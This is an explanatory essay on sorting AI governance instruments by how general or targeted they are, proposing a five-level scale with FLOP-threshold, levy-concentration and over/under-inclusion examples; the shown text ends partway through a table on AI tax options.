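# Classifying AI governance instruments by how general or targeted they are

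## AI governance instruments and earlier ways of sorting them

AI governance instruments are the means governments use to change how people and companies build, sell and use artificial intelligence, such as taxes, reporting duties, licences, bans and orders. They vary widely in breadth. A tax on computing power would affect everyone who buys it, including weather services and film studios that may have little to do with AI, while an order against the release of one model affects one company. Rules for all hospitals that use diagnostic software, or for all companies that train models above a certain size, fall between the two.

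An instrument's generality is how wide a set of people, firms, models or activities it covers, and how little it singles any of them out. A targeted instrument covers a small set, which the government picks by a narrow criterion, by an individual decision or by name. Generality is separate from force, which is how strongly an instrument constrains those it covers. For example, a law that forbids everyone in a country to make a certain kind of fake image is broad and forceful, while a small charge on three companies is narrow and mild. The two properties are easy to confuse because the most familiar narrow measures, such as an order to take a product off the shelves, also tend to be harsh.

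### Where a rule can act

Governments can regulate an AI system at several points in its development, the earliest of which is hardware. Developers train and run large models on thousands of specialised chips in data centres that use a lot of electricity. A government can tax the chips, require a permit for the data centre or limit its power supply.

The next stage is research computing, in which a developer tests designs, mostly on smaller models, before committing to a large one. A rule at this stage might cap the computing power a company uses for such experiments. An outsider would struggle to tell these experiments apart from other work on the same chips.

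The training run comes next, a single computing process that produces or substantially changes a model. A model consists largely of numbers called parameters, and training adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts its training data well. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 applied at this stage, requiring developers of advanced systems to report the computation used to train them, according to *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), a comparison of five AI laws and bills. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

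Once the model is finished, its developer can sell access to it, publish its parameters or keep it in-house, and a government can set conditions on any of these. China's Interim Measures for generative AI require developers to register their models and carry out security assessments before public release. The last stage is use. The same model may draft letters in one office and screen job applicants in another, and a rule can treat these uses differently. The European Union's AI Act began with rules on use. Its first draft, of April 2021, banned practices such as social scoring, the rating of people by their behaviour, and lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models later.

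These stages aren't ordered from general to targeted. A charge on all data-centre electricity and a refusal to let one company build one data centre both act on hardware, but the charge is far broader.

Rules about training need a unit of size, and the usual one is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: a single piece of arithmetic, such as one addition or one multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. A common rule of thumb estimates the FLOP in a training run as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the fragments of text from which the model learns. (For each parameter and token, about two operations go into making a prediction and about four into working out how to correct it.) Take a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text:

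6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, the run needs about 174,000 chip-days. 10,000 chips would finish it in a little over 17 days and 1,000 chips in just under six months, using the same number of FLOP.

The unit matters when a law defines a threshold, because FLOP measure an amount of computation, while operations per second measure a machine's speed. The two are often confused. *Comparing Apples to Oranges*, for example, describes the threshold in Biden's order as floating-point operations "per second". A per-second threshold would cover large data centres regardless of what their owners ran in them, whereas a FLOP threshold covers large training runs even if the developer carries them out slowly.

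### The basic instruments

The names of the instruments come from everyday legal language, and statutes use them loosely. A tax is a compulsory payment to the state that buys the payer no particular service. A levy is a charge on a specific activity or industry, often with the proceeds reserved for a related purpose. A compute levy charges for computing power, whether measured in chips, electricity or FLOP. A duty is a legal obligation to do something, such as test a model or report an accident, and is different from a customs duty, which is a tax on imports. A licence is a permission that someone must hold before doing what the law otherwise forbids. A ban forbids an activity. An order is a decision in which an authority tells an identified party what to do or stop doing. A named order goes to one identified company or concerns one identified model. Executive Order 14110 was not an order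 in this sense, because its reporting requirement applied to a class of developers.

An instrument's name gives a rough idea of its force but very little idea of its generality. Of these six instruments, only the order has a breadth built into its definition. A tax can fall on every buyer of electricity or only on the owners of the five largest data centres. A licence can be required for selling any chatbot, or only for starting a training run that perhaps two companies could afford.

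How general a rule is depends partly on how many companies it covers and partly on how the lawmaker picks them out. Suppose one statute imposes a testing duty on any company whose training runs exceed some number of FLOP, and three companies currently exceed it. A second statute imposes the same duty on those three companies by name. The first has a trigger, a condition that brings a company under the rule, so a fourth company could meet it next year, or one of the three could drop out by training smaller models. The second covers its three companies whatever they do, until the legislature changes the list. The second statute is more targeted, although both currently cover the same three companies.

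### Hood's tools and Lowi's coercion

Political scientists have been sorting policy instruments for decades, usually treating breadth as a secondary criterion. Christopher Hood, a British scholar of public administration, developed the scheme that addresses breadth most directly. He set it out in *Tools of Government* (1983) and revised it with Helen Margetts in *The Tools of Government in the Digital Age* (2007).

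Hood starts from the resources a government has. IPPA's *The Policy Instrument Approaches* (2017), a short guide from the International Public Policy Association, defines the four he identifies. Nodality is being at the centre of social and information networks. Authority is the legal or official power to command or prohibit. Treasure is money and anything exchangeable like it, and organisation is a stock of people, skills, land, buildings and technology. Governments can use each resource in two ways. *Christopher Hood* (Page and McLean, 2025), a British Academy memoir, explains that Hood calls the tools "effectors" when governments use them to shape the world and "detectors" when governments use them to find out about it. A duty to report large training runs uses authority as a detector, because it lets officials know that a run is happening but changes little about the run itself.

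Hood then divides each kind of tool by whether a government directs it at an individual, a group or everyone. Combining these three audiences with the four resources gives a grid, and AI policy can fill every cell. The examples below illustrate the effector side of the grid only.

| Resource | One individual or firm | A group | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodality | A private warning to one developer about a flaw in its model | Safety guidance for hospitals that use diagnostic AI | A public notice about scams with cloned voices |
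| Authority | An order to one company not to release one model | A testing duty for developers above a FLOP threshold | A ban on AI-generated intimate images of real people |
| Treasure | A contract with one company for safety research | Grants of money for computing to universities | A computing voucher that any resident may claim |
| Organisation | State engineers who inspect one company's data centre | A public computing centre for small firms | A state service that checks images for anyone who asks |

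Moving along a row changes the breadth but not the resource, which is close to what a scale of generality needs. Most disputes about AI regulation concern the authority row. However, the columns are coarse: "a group" may be three companies or three million users, and Hood's division gives no way to rank the two.

The middle column may also be growing. In a 2007 session, Margetts raised the prospect of a "sharpening" of government's tools as technology helps officials "group-target" their treatments, according to a summary published by ICTlogy (2007). A FLOP threshold fits that description fairly well. If nobody could measure training runs, a legislature worried about large ones would have to write a rule for all developers or name specific developers.

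Hood wondered in the book whether collecting and displaying tools was any more useful than collecting stamps. According to Page and McLean, he concluded that it probably had little practical use, except to bring some order to a complicated subject and perhaps to make policymakers reflect a little more on their choices. Page and McLean say Hood's scheme has lasted because it is clear and simple. IPPA's guide notes that the drawback of this simplicity is a radical reduction of the core concepts of public policy.

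Theodore Lowi, an American political scientist, started from coercion. He wanted to explain how the type of a policy shapes the politics around it, and in *Four Systems of Policy, Politics, and Choice* (1972) he sorted policies by two properties, which Gustavsson (1980), in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics*, summarises as the likelihood and the applicability of coercion. Likelihood is a matter of whether coercion is remote or immediate. Applicability is a matter of whether it works on individual conduct or on the environment in which people act. The combinations give four types:

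- Distributive policy, where coercion is remote and works on individual conduct. A grant of computing time to a particular laboratory would be an AI example.
- Regulatory policy, where it is immediate and works on individual conduct, as in a ban on releasing untested models.
- Redistributive policy, where it is immediate and works on the environment. A compute levy that raised the price of computing for all buyers would probably belong here.
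- Constituent policy, where it is remote and works on the environment, such as the founding of a new AI agency.

Lowi's distinction between conduct and environment resembles the distinction between targeted and general instruments, and for taxes the two mostly give the same result. A levy that changes the price of computing, for example, doesn't require an official to assess any particular company. The results differ for bans. A nationwide ban on social scoring, like a speed limit, binds everyone in the country but applies to each person's conduct separately. Both are regulatory policies in Lowi's scheme, and so is an order to one company to withdraw one model, even though the social scoring ban is among the broadest instruments and the order is among the narrowest.

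Gustavsson compares Lowi with James Q. Wilson, who classified policy changes by whether they disperse or concentrate costs and benefits. Wilson's scheme is closer than Lowi's to a classification by breadth, since a targeted instrument nearly always concentrates its costs. But an instrument that concentrates costs isn't always targeted. A compute levy might apply to every buyer and still fall mainly on the few companies that buy the most.

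Lowi's categories were also hard to use. In *Comment on Theodore J. Lowi's 'The State in Politics'*, a political scientist who had spent a fair amount of time trying to classify policies admits never being able to decide where to draw the lines between the categories. The government agencies of most interest seemed to administer several types of policy at once.

### One instrument, several classes

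That complaint applies well beyond Lowi. In *Using Instrument Typologies in Comparative Research*, Capano and Engeli examined the five typologies that public policy scholars cite most and found that they class the same instrument differently. Evert Vedung sorts instruments by degree of coercion into regulation, economic means and information, or "sticks, carrots and sermons". Anne Schneider and Helen Ingram sort them by assumptions about why people behave as they do. Vedung classes a sanction as regulation because it coerces, while Schneider and Ingram class it as an incentive because people comply to avoid it. Vedung treats a tariff as an economic instrument, but Schneider and Ingram treat it as an exercise of authority because it lays down a rule.

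The same label can also mean different things in different typologies. "Capacity building" appears in two of the five. Schneider and Ingram use it for information, training and education, while Lorraine McDonnell and Richard Elmore use it for a transfer of money for investment. A course for AI inspectors would count under the first definition and a grant for a university computing cluster under the second.

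In Hood's scheme, one instrument can draw on several resources, a problem Capano and Engeli take from earlier critics. A tax programme involves both treasure and authority, since a tax rests on law. Sorting instruments by purpose raises a similar problem. A reporting requirement is a learning tool if it helps companies see their mistakes, and an incentive if the reports are public and embarrass the worst performers.

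Earlier schemes classify a compute levy in different ways. It belongs with Vedung's economic means, but in Hood's scheme it uses both treasure and authority. Schneider and Ingram might call it an incentive, since it makes large training runs less attractive, or an authority tool, by analogy with the tariff. Two researchers counting the "economic" instruments in ten countries' AI policies could therefore report different totals even if both read every law correctly.

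Capano and Engeli rate three of the five typologies, including Vedung's, as low in reliability, meaning that different researchers are unlikely to code the same material in the same way. They rate Hood's and Lester Salamon's as intermediate. Vedung and Salamon both place instruments along a continuum of coerciveness, which makes the criticism of them especially relevant to anyone building a scale. According to Capano and Engeli, neither explains in much detail how to place instruments or fully justifies his own placements.

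Capano and Engeli advise scholars to stop adding typologies and learn the strengths and weaknesses of the existing ones, because a new one would probably have the same flaws. This seems to count against a scale of generality too. But none of the five typologies takes breadth as its main principle, so the scale would not duplicate them. A levy could be an economic instrument in Vedung's typology and also have a position on the scale. And Salamon, whom Capano and Engeli quote with some approval, thought multiple classifications entirely appropriate because each shows a different side of the instruments.

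The objection about reliability is harder to answer. A continuum removes the need to assign each instrument to a box, but two people can still place the same instrument at different points. A usable scale needs rules set in advance for what to count (firms, models or activities), which population to count in, and how to treat an instrument whose parts differ in breadth. Without these rules, it would repeat the fault that Capano and Engeli find in Vedung and Salamon.

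Older inventories of policy instruments offer little help in sorting them by how general or targeted they are. Department of Justice Canada's *There Ought to Be a Law!*, an overview of how governments choose instruments, tabulates six of these inventories. The economist Étienne Kirschen listed 62 kinds of instrument by how they affect production, markets and distribution. Stephen Linder and Guy Peters listed 24, based on how policymakers see their own tools. Bruce Doern and Richard Phidd listed 26 and arranged them on a scale of coercion. According to Schneider and Ingram's *Behavioral Assumptions of Policy Tools*, Doern and Wilson had already suggested in 1974 that all instruments could be placed on such a scale, and that policies would move towards the more coercive end over time. A scale of coercion doesn't measure how targeted an instrument is, since it would put a ban on one AI model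 and a ban on all models at much the same point.

### What taxonomies of AI regulation sort by

Work on AI regulation has produced taxonomies of its own, and these mostly classify whole laws. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* is a detailed example. It leaves out voluntary guidelines, and it criticises an earlier framework from CEIMIA, a Montreal centre of expertise on AI, for treating them alongside enforceable rules. It then compares the EU's AI Act, Executive Order 14110, China's Interim Measures and bills from Canada and Brazil on eleven metrics:

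- whether the law is in force, whether lawmakers wrote it specifically for AI, and how mature the country's other digital law is;
- which sectors it reaches, how authorities enforce it, which sanctions they can impose, and what standards, audits and expertise put it into practice;
- how far it aligns with international frameworks, and whom the government consulted;
- whether it works before harm occurs (*ex ante*) or afterwards (*ex post*), and whether it focuses on a technology or on applications.

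The metric for reach records whether a law addresses industry, government agencies or individuals. Despite its name, it doesn't measure generality, because a law for every software company and a law for three of them would both score as "industry". The distinction between technology and application concerns the stage at which a rule acts, and is related to the argument over whether regulation should apply to a company, a model or a use. It indicates little about breadth, because a rule for one rare application can be far narrower than a rule for all generative AI.

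The distinction between horizontal regulation, which covers many sectors under one framework, and vertical regulation, which works sector by sector, comes closer to a scale of generality. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* finds the EU, Canada and Brazil mainly horizontal, the United States historically vertical, and China in between, though it also finds that every framework mixes the two to some degree. The EU's AI Act, for example, bans certain practices, requires assessments of high-risk systems before they reach the market, and adds supplementary rules for general-purpose models. Each of these covers a different set of people, so a scale of generality would have to place them one by one rather than give the whole Act a single position.

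*Future Trends in Global AI Governance* (Schiff, 2026) already uses "broad" and "targeted" in a different sense. It proposes five dimensions on which AI governance may develop: how centralised it is, how robust its monitoring and enforcement are, how readily its rules adapt, how far private companies lead it, and whether its social scope is broad or targeted. Scope here means the range of issues covered. Governance with a targeted scope deals with a few technical problems, such as algorithmic bias, privacy and explainability, while a broad scope also includes issues such as human rights, the environment and global inequality. This is separate from how many actors an instrument applies to. A statute on algorithmic bias alone would be targeted in Schiff's sense even if it bound every employer in a country, which would make it highly general as an instrument. An order that made one company answer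 for its model's effects on privacy, elections and the climate would have a broad scope but apply to a single firm.

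## How to place an instrument between general and targeted

No established scale ranks AI instruments by generality. The one below is a working convention that draws on the older study of policy instruments and on definitions in recent AI law. It consists of six questions, asked in this order:

1. What does the rule attach to?
2. How many companies, models or training runs does it cover today?
3. Does it apply to everyone, to whoever meets a criterion, to cases that officials decide one at a time, or to a named target?
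4. How well does it fit the harm that lawmakers want to prevent?
5. How much discretion do officials keep?
6. How will its coverage drift?

The third answer gives the instrument a level from one to five, and the other answers are kept beside it as a short record. The order of the questions matters because you have to know whether a rule applies to companies or to models before you can count what it covers. Each part of a mixed instrument, such as the EU's AI Act, needs its own record.

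### What the rule attaches to

A rule can apply to chips, buildings, companies, training runs, finished models or uses. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, from the Institute for Law & AI, discusses five elements that a legal definition of the most advanced models might include: technical inputs such as training compute, capabilities, risk, how unfamiliar the model is, and the setting where people use it.

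The elements closest to the harm are the hardest to measure. A developer can estimate a model's training compute before the run starts, but compute is only a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Capability is a better guide, but developers generally can't measure it until they have trained the model, so a capability test is a poor way to decide who may start a training run. Risk is even harder to measure. A rule can also target what is unfamiliar, as the US Toxic Substances Control Act does by requiring a licence to manufacture any chemical that isn't on a government list of known substances. A similar rule for AI would gradually stop covering models as regulators came to understand them.

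Lawmakers also have to choose who bears the obligation, and it needn't be the company that built the model. For tracking how people use AI, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends paying attention to the companies that host models for download or run them for customers. A reporting duty for hosts could cover the same models as one for developers but bind a quite different number of companies.

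The label "horizontal" helps place an instrument between general and targeted, but it doesn't replace counting the parties the instrument binds. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) uses the word for any rule that applies to AI as such. That would include a testing duty for training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, which might bind only five companies.

### How many it covers today

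The count depends heavily on the unit. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) estimate that models trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest one used about 90% of the compute spent training notable models in 2023. A rule for the 11 such models in their data would cover a small share of the year's models but most of the training compute. Generality is mainly about who has to comply, so the best default is to count the companies or people the rule binds, and to also count models or training runs when the rule applies to those.

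In practice, counts are usually estimates. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, identified 33 publicly disclosed models probably trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than that amount poses systemic risk. For some models without published details, Epoch inferred the compute from benchmark scores. Its count probably dates from 2025, since Kumar and Manning give about 30 for April of that year. Their median forecast for the end of 2026 is 77 models, with a 90% interval from 51 to 119.

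Even a perfect count of models above a threshold wouldn't equal the number the law covers. Kumar and Manning point out that the EU won't regulate models available only in other jurisdictions, such as China, so their figures overstate the Act's coverage. But the figures could also be too low, because companies that modify someone else's model may have obligations too.

A simple count has a further weakness, which is that it gives the same weight to a company that pays a billion dollars and a company that pays a hundred. This is how a rule can have high formal generality, meaning that it is wide as written, and low actual generality, meaning that it reaches few in practice. For taxes and levies, the effective number of payers makes the difference visible:

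effective number of payers = 1 ÷ (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Each *s* is one payer's share of the total revenue. (Competition economists use the same sum of squares to measure how concentrated a market is.) If three companies pay 50%, 30% and 20% of a levy, the squares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which add up to 0.38, and 1 ÷ 0.38 is about 2.6. If the three companies paid equal shares, the result would be exactly 3.

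Suppose a levy has 1,000 payers, of which three pay 45%, 27% and 18% of the total while the other 997 split the remaining 10% equally. The squared shares add up to about 0.308, so the effective number of payers is 3.2. The levy is formally general, but in practice it is close to a charge on three companies.

That doesn't prove that the legislature was aiming at the three. They may simply buy most of the computing power, so that any proportional levy would give a similar result. Comparing the effective number of payers with the effective number of buyers, calculated the same way from purchases, shows how much of the result comes from the market. Suppose five companies buy 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5 units of computing. The effective number of buyers is about 3.5, and a proportional levy has the same effective number of payers. If the legislature then exempts each company's first 25 units, only two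 companies pay, on 15 and 5 units, and the effective number of payers falls to 1.6. The 3.5 reflects the market's concentration, but the drop to 1.6 comes from the exemption, which narrows the levy even if there is a good reason for it.

The formula also works for instruments that raise no money. The shares can be of the total compliance cost for a reporting duty, or of the activity it stops for a ban.

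### The five levels

| Level | Who comes under the instrument | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Whole economy | Everyone who does some ordinary thing, whether or not it involves AI | A tax on every purchase of computing power |
| 2. Whole AI sector | Everyone who develops, sells or uses AI | A token tax on the text and data that any AI model processes |
| 3. Class set by a criterion | Whoever meets a stated test | A testing duty for training runs above a FLOP threshold |
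| 4. Case decided individually | Whoever officials select, under a procedure that could apply to many | A power to demand an audit of any model that an agency judges risky |
| 5. Named target | The company or model that the instrument identifies | An order to one company to withdraw one model |

Every rule has a criterion, since even a tax on computing power applies only to people who buy it. An instrument belongs at level three if its criterion separates some AI developers or users from others. The two statutes in the earlier example bind the same three companies, but the one with a FLOP trigger is at level three and the one that lists the companies is at level five.

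Levels four and five are easy to confuse because an individual decision usually produces a document that names a company. The power to make such decisions is at level four, since any company's model could come up for review, while the order that follows a review is at level five. Similarly, the part of a licensing law that defines who needs a licence is at level three, and the part under which officials grant or refuse each licence is at level four.

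A higher level doesn't always mean fewer companies. An agency that decides individual applications from 5,000 clinics works at level four, while a FLOP threshold that three companies meet is at level three. So the record should give both the level and the count, as in "level three, 40 runs".

### Force as a separate column

People often assume that taxes are general and bans are targeted. If they were right, realistic examples would bunch together in two corners of a table that sets breadth against force. They don't:

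| Level | Price | Duty | Required permission | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole economy | A tax on all computing power | A duty on every data-centre owner to report electricity use | A permit for any new data centre | A moratorium on all new data centres |
| Whole AI sector | A token tax on every model | A duty to label all AI-generated images | A licence to sell any AI service | A ban on social scoring with any AI system |
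| Class set by a criterion | A tax on only the most capable models | A testing duty above a FLOP threshold | A licence for training runs above a threshold | A ban on training runs above a higher threshold |
| Case decided individually | A grid charge that officials set for each data centre | An audit that an agency may demand after a review | A release permit that an agency may demand after a review | A power to prohibit a model after an investigation |
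| Named target | A special fee for one company | A duty on one company to report its incidents | A rule that one company must clear each release with the government | An order to withdraw one model |

Even among plausible proposals, bans aren't always targeted and taxes aren't always general. The moratorium on data centres would ban construction by every builder, including one whose customers use it to store photos. Perhaps four companies would pay the tax on only the most capable models.

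A ban hurts a wrongly included harmless company far more than a 1% tax does, so lawmakers have a stronger reason to define a ban narrowly. This is a reason to expect more forceful statutes to be somewhat narrower on average, but it doesn't help determine how general or targeted a particular statute is.

### How well it fits the harm

A rule is over-inclusive to the extent that it covers harmless cases and under-inclusive to the extent that it misses harmful ones, and it can easily be both. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) warns that AI rules based on technical proxies may miss systems that are built by another method but produce the same worrying results.

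An invented example shows how to measure the two errors. Suppose companies carry out 1,000 training runs in a year, 10 of which would produce a dangerous model. A government considers three instruments: a levy on all runs, a testing duty above a FLOP threshold, and an order that names particular runs.

| Instrument | Runs covered | Dangerous runs covered | Dangerous share of those covered | Share of dangerous runs caught |
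|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levy | 1,000 | 10 | 10 ÷ 1,000 = 1% | 10 ÷ 10 = 100% |
| Threshold | 40 | 8 | 8 ÷ 40 = 20% | 8 ÷ 10 = 80% |
| Order | 3 | 3 | 3 ÷ 3 = 100% | 3 ÷ 10 = 30% |

A low figure in the fourth column indicates over-inclusion, and a low figure in the last column indicates under-inclusion. The levy covers 990 harmless runs and misses no dangerous ones. The threshold covers 32 harmless runs and 8 dangerous ones, and misses 2 dangerous ones. That is a good result, since 40 runs picked at random would include 0.4 dangerous ones on average. The order covers no harmless runs but misses 7 dangerous ones.

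The best choice among the three depends on how much worse it is to miss a dangerous run than to cover a harmless one. Suppose that covering a harmless run wastes one unit of money and missing a dangerous run does harm worth *h* units. The total loss is then 990 under the levy, 32 + 2*h* under the threshold and 7*h* under the order. The threshold has the smallest loss if *h* is between 6.4 and 479. This range is wide, which suggests why instruments of middling breadth often look attractive.

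The calculation assumes, however, that all three instruments place the same burden on each covered run and stop every dangerous run they cover. A small levy that cost each harmless run only a twentieth of a unit would reduce the waste from 990 to about 50, but a developer of a dangerous model might well pay it and carry on. "Caught" in the table means only that the instrument applies to the run, and whether the instrument changes what the developer does depends on how strong it is.

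The progression from 1% to 100% also comes from the numbers chosen. If officials named three runs and two were harmless, their order would score 33% on the first measure, only a little better than the threshold, and 10% on the second, worse than the threshold. A levy could miss dangerous runs if developers carried them out abroad. In real cases nobody knows exactly which runs are dangerous, so both percentages are estimates, and people who disagree about the risks of AI will disagree about these estimates too.

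Drafters can shift the balance by adding a second condition. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains how versions of California's SB 1047, a bill on advanced models that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, did this in opposite directions. The May 2024 version covered models above 10²⁶ FLOP *or* with performance similar to what that much computing would have achieved in 2024. This guarded against under-inclusion by bringing in capable models that needed less computing. The final version covered models above 10²⁶ FLOP *and* with a training cost above $100 million, which guarded against over-inclusion as computing became cheaper. In the invented example, an "or" might raise the threshold's coverage to 60 runs, 9 of them dangerous, for scores of 15% and 90%. An "and" might cut it to 25 runs, 7 of them dangerous, for scores of 28% and 70%.

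### Diver's three tests of a rule's wording

A rule can fit the harm well on paper and still fail because nobody can tell what it requires. The legal scholar Colin Diver separated the two problems in 1983. Diver, in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, tests a rule for three qualities:

- transparency, which means that its words have well-defined and widely accepted meanings among the people it addresses;
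- accessibility, which means that they can apply it to a concrete situation without too much difficulty or effort;
- congruence, which means that it produces the behaviour the policymaker wanted.

His example is a rule about when commercial pilots must retire. The policymaker wants pilots to stop when the expected cost of the accidents they might cause exceeds the cost of replacing them. One version of the rule bars anyone from flying after their sixtieth birthday. It is transparent, but it grounds many safe pilots and may let some unsafe ones continue. Another bars anyone who poses "an unreasonable risk of an accident" from flying. It seems congruent and is easy to remember, but people will disagree about what it means. The last uses tables that combine age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and other measurements. It is objective and may be accurate, but takes a lot of work to apply.

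Executive Order 14110's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP works like the rule that bars pilots from flying after their sixtieth birthday. The order also contained a looser definition, which covered models with high performance at tasks that pose "a serious risk to security" and resembles the rule on unreasonable risk. The EU's AI Act lists seven criteria for judging whether a model has systemic risk, including its number of parameters, the size or quality of its training data and its number of users. Diver considered a similar compromise for pilots, a general standard followed by a list of factors, and thought that it added relatively little transparency if the meaning and weight of each factor were left unspecified.

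Diver also describes an experiment that could measure the three qualities. Researchers would give hypothetical cases to a random sample of the people a rule addresses and ask them to apply it. How often respondents agree with one another would measure transparency, how often they agree with the rulemaker's intended answers would measure congruence, and the time or money they spend would measure accessibility. He calls these measures expensive proxies at best, but a small version would be feasible for an AI bill, for instance by asking a group of compliance lawyers to apply the bill to twenty descriptions of models.

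None of the three qualities is the same as generality. A rule at any of the five levels can be transparent or vague. But the tests do bear on two of the six questions, those about fit and discretion. Congruence is close to fit, but a rule with a well-chosen target can still produce the wrong results if it is badly understood. As Diver puts it, making a rule more transparent may exchange errors of misapplication for errors of misspecification. Transparency matters for discretion because a vague rule leaves somebody, often an official, to decide what it means.

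The Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure, had generally favoured precise rules. Diver, who based his article partly on a report for the Conference, argues that the best degree of precision varies from rule to rule. Transparent wording makes compliance more likely and disputes easier to settle. However, it is harder to draft, because drafters must settle their disagreements to draw exact lines, and it is more likely to put cases in the wrong category. He expects flexible or intricate rules where such mistakes do serious harm, and simple ones where an agency handles many cases. A law for three frontier developers would cover few cases with high stakes, so on Diver's reasoning it could have looser wording than a law for every company that runs a chatbot.

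### How much discretion officials keep

Officials may have discretion over who a rule covers, what it requires, or both, but only discretion over who it covers affects its level. If an agency may waive a FLOP threshold on request, and waives it for 30 of the 40 runs that exceed it, the rule is at level three as written but operates largely at level four. Diver notes that processing waivers can use up many of the resources that a simple rule was supposed to save.

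*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes several degrees of this discretion. The final SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the number of FLOP in the definition but nothing else. Executive Order 14110 let the Department of Commerce choose the whole "set of technical conditions" that would trigger its reporting requirements. The EU's AI Act sets a FLOP threshold and also lets the European Commission designate a model by decision, which gives that part of the Act one route at level three and another at level four.

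How much discretion a rule leaves over what it requires depends on how specific the rule is. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes a spectrum from principles, such as a requirement that frontier AI systems be safe and secure, to specific rules, such as a requirement to evaluate models with a particular protocol. Principles adapt more easily to new knowledge, but they give developers less certainty and cost more to enforce. The paper recommends starting mostly with principles, under close oversight, and probably moving towards rules over time. Regulators could do this without making the instrument more or less general, because the principle and the protocol might bind exactly the same developers.

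Licences tend to give officials a lot of discretion. Diver observes that the standards for granting them are usually less transparent than prohibitions, because they mainly address licensing officials rather than the public and call for predictions about complicated matters such as the effects of a new competitor. He expects clearer standards where officials decide a great many small cases, as with driving licences. Licensing the largest training runs would not involve many small cases, so a licence of this kind should probably be recorded as high in discretion unless the statute sets firm tests.

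### How coverage will drift

A rule's coverage can change even when the rule is not amended. This happened with US export controls on supercomputers in the 1990s and early 2000s, which defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform each second. Ordinary commercial computers soon became fast enough to qualify, and the Clinton administration had to raise the threshold repeatedly. Eventually the unit became obsolete, and the controls were ineffective at best for several years afterward.

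Fixed FLOP thresholds are also coming to cover more models. Kumar and Manning forecast how many models developers will have released above such thresholds by the end of each year. They project the total compute available for AI, estimate the share used for training, and divide that share among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023. Their median forecast for models above 10²⁵ FLOP rises from 23 at the end of 2024 to 165 (90% interval 103 to 306) at the end of 2028. For 10²⁶ FLOP, the median for the end of 2028 is 81.

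The paper also tests a threshold that moves with the technology, covering any new model within a factor of ten of the largest so far. The median forecast is 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028. The 165 models forecast for the fixed threshold are a running total, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Subtracting each year's median from the next gives roughly 22 new models above 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and 48 in 2028. The number of new models covered each year therefore more than doubles under the fixed threshold and stays about the same under the moving one. The forecasts rest on only a few years of data, and the interval for the moving threshold runs from about 6 to 35 models a year. But a fixed threshold seems bound to cover more models as long as training runs keep getting larger. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to cope with many qualifying models or raise the threshold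 over time.

While more models cross a training compute threshold, the threshold may also miss more models with frontier capabilities. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports four techniques that Pistillo and Villalobos identified for building such a model below the threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse parts of other models, expand an existing model, or use unusually large amounts of computing when the model answers questions rather than during training. The thresholds in the EU's AI Act and Executive Order 14110 don't count that last kind of computing.

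Some years later in the invented example, the threshold covers 120 runs, 12 of them dangerous, while another 8 dangerous runs stay below it. The dangerous share of covered runs has fallen from 20% to 10%, and the share of dangerous runs caught has fallen from 80% to 60%. But the rule covers more dangerous runs than before, so an agency that reported only raw counts would appear to be doing better.

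Some drift is deliberate. Companies may redesign a product to fall just outside a definition, which the legal scholar Dan Burk calls "perverse innovations". In *Sizing Up Categories*, the legal scholar Lee Anne Fennell describes two opposite remedies for costly or inaccurate categories: splitting, which makes them finer, and lumping, which makes them broader. For AI, splitting could mean a charge that rises smoothly with FLOP, so that a developer would gain little by staying just below any threshold. Lumping could mean a single duty for all developers, which would leave no line within the industry to exploit. Lumping moves an instrument from level three to level two, and splitting may too if the lowest rate applies to everyone.

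### Typical misplacements

The most common mistake is to judge how general or targeted an instrument is by its name. An analyst can easily check for this by replacing "tax" with "ban", or the reverse, while keeping the description of who is covered the same. If the placement changes, it was based on the instrument's force rather than on whom it covers.

Another mistake is to measure the text instead of the coverage. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) uses a database of more than 1,000 laws, standards and other documents, each scored from 1 to 3 for how extensively it discusses each of 24 types of risk and 14 economic sectors. This is sensible for finding neglected subjects, but the scores, like Schiff's "scope", concern the range of issues. A one-line tax on all computing power would score as narrow despite its broad coverage. A scale makes this mistake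 if a longer preamble would change an instrument's position on it.

An instrument's level depends on whom it binds, meaning those who could break it, rather than on everyone it affects. An order to withdraw a popular model may disrupt the work of millions of customers, but it binds only the company that sells the model. The order therefore stays at level five, and the disruption belongs in an account of its consequences.

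Some rules are worded as classes but work as lists. A statute that applies to "any company that released a model above 10²⁵ FLOP before this Act took effect" names nobody, but the group it covers is fixed because membership depends on past conduct, so the statute belongs at level five. A class that is formally open can also be a disguised list if the statute adds conditions (a certain number of users, a certain kind of ownership, headquarters in a certain state) until only one company fits. The sign of such a list is a condition that has no plausible connection with the harm.

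A rule can also look more targeted than it is. If an agency publishes a register of the companies that exceed a FLOP threshold, for example, a reader could mistake the rule for a set of named orders. But the rule is at level three if the agency must add companies that rise above the threshold and remove those that fall below it, because the register then only records how the criterion currently applies.

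## Taxes, compute levies and limits on data centres

Most of the broad AI instruments that American lawmakers proposed in 2026 are taxes. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) sorts the options into six groups by what they tax and who pays, without recommending one over the others. The table lists the groups roughly from widest to narrowest and adds their levels on the scale.

| Group | Number of taxes | Who pays | Usual level |
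|---|---|---|---|
| General tax reforms | 5 | Businesses, investors, wealthy individuals and heirs | 1 |
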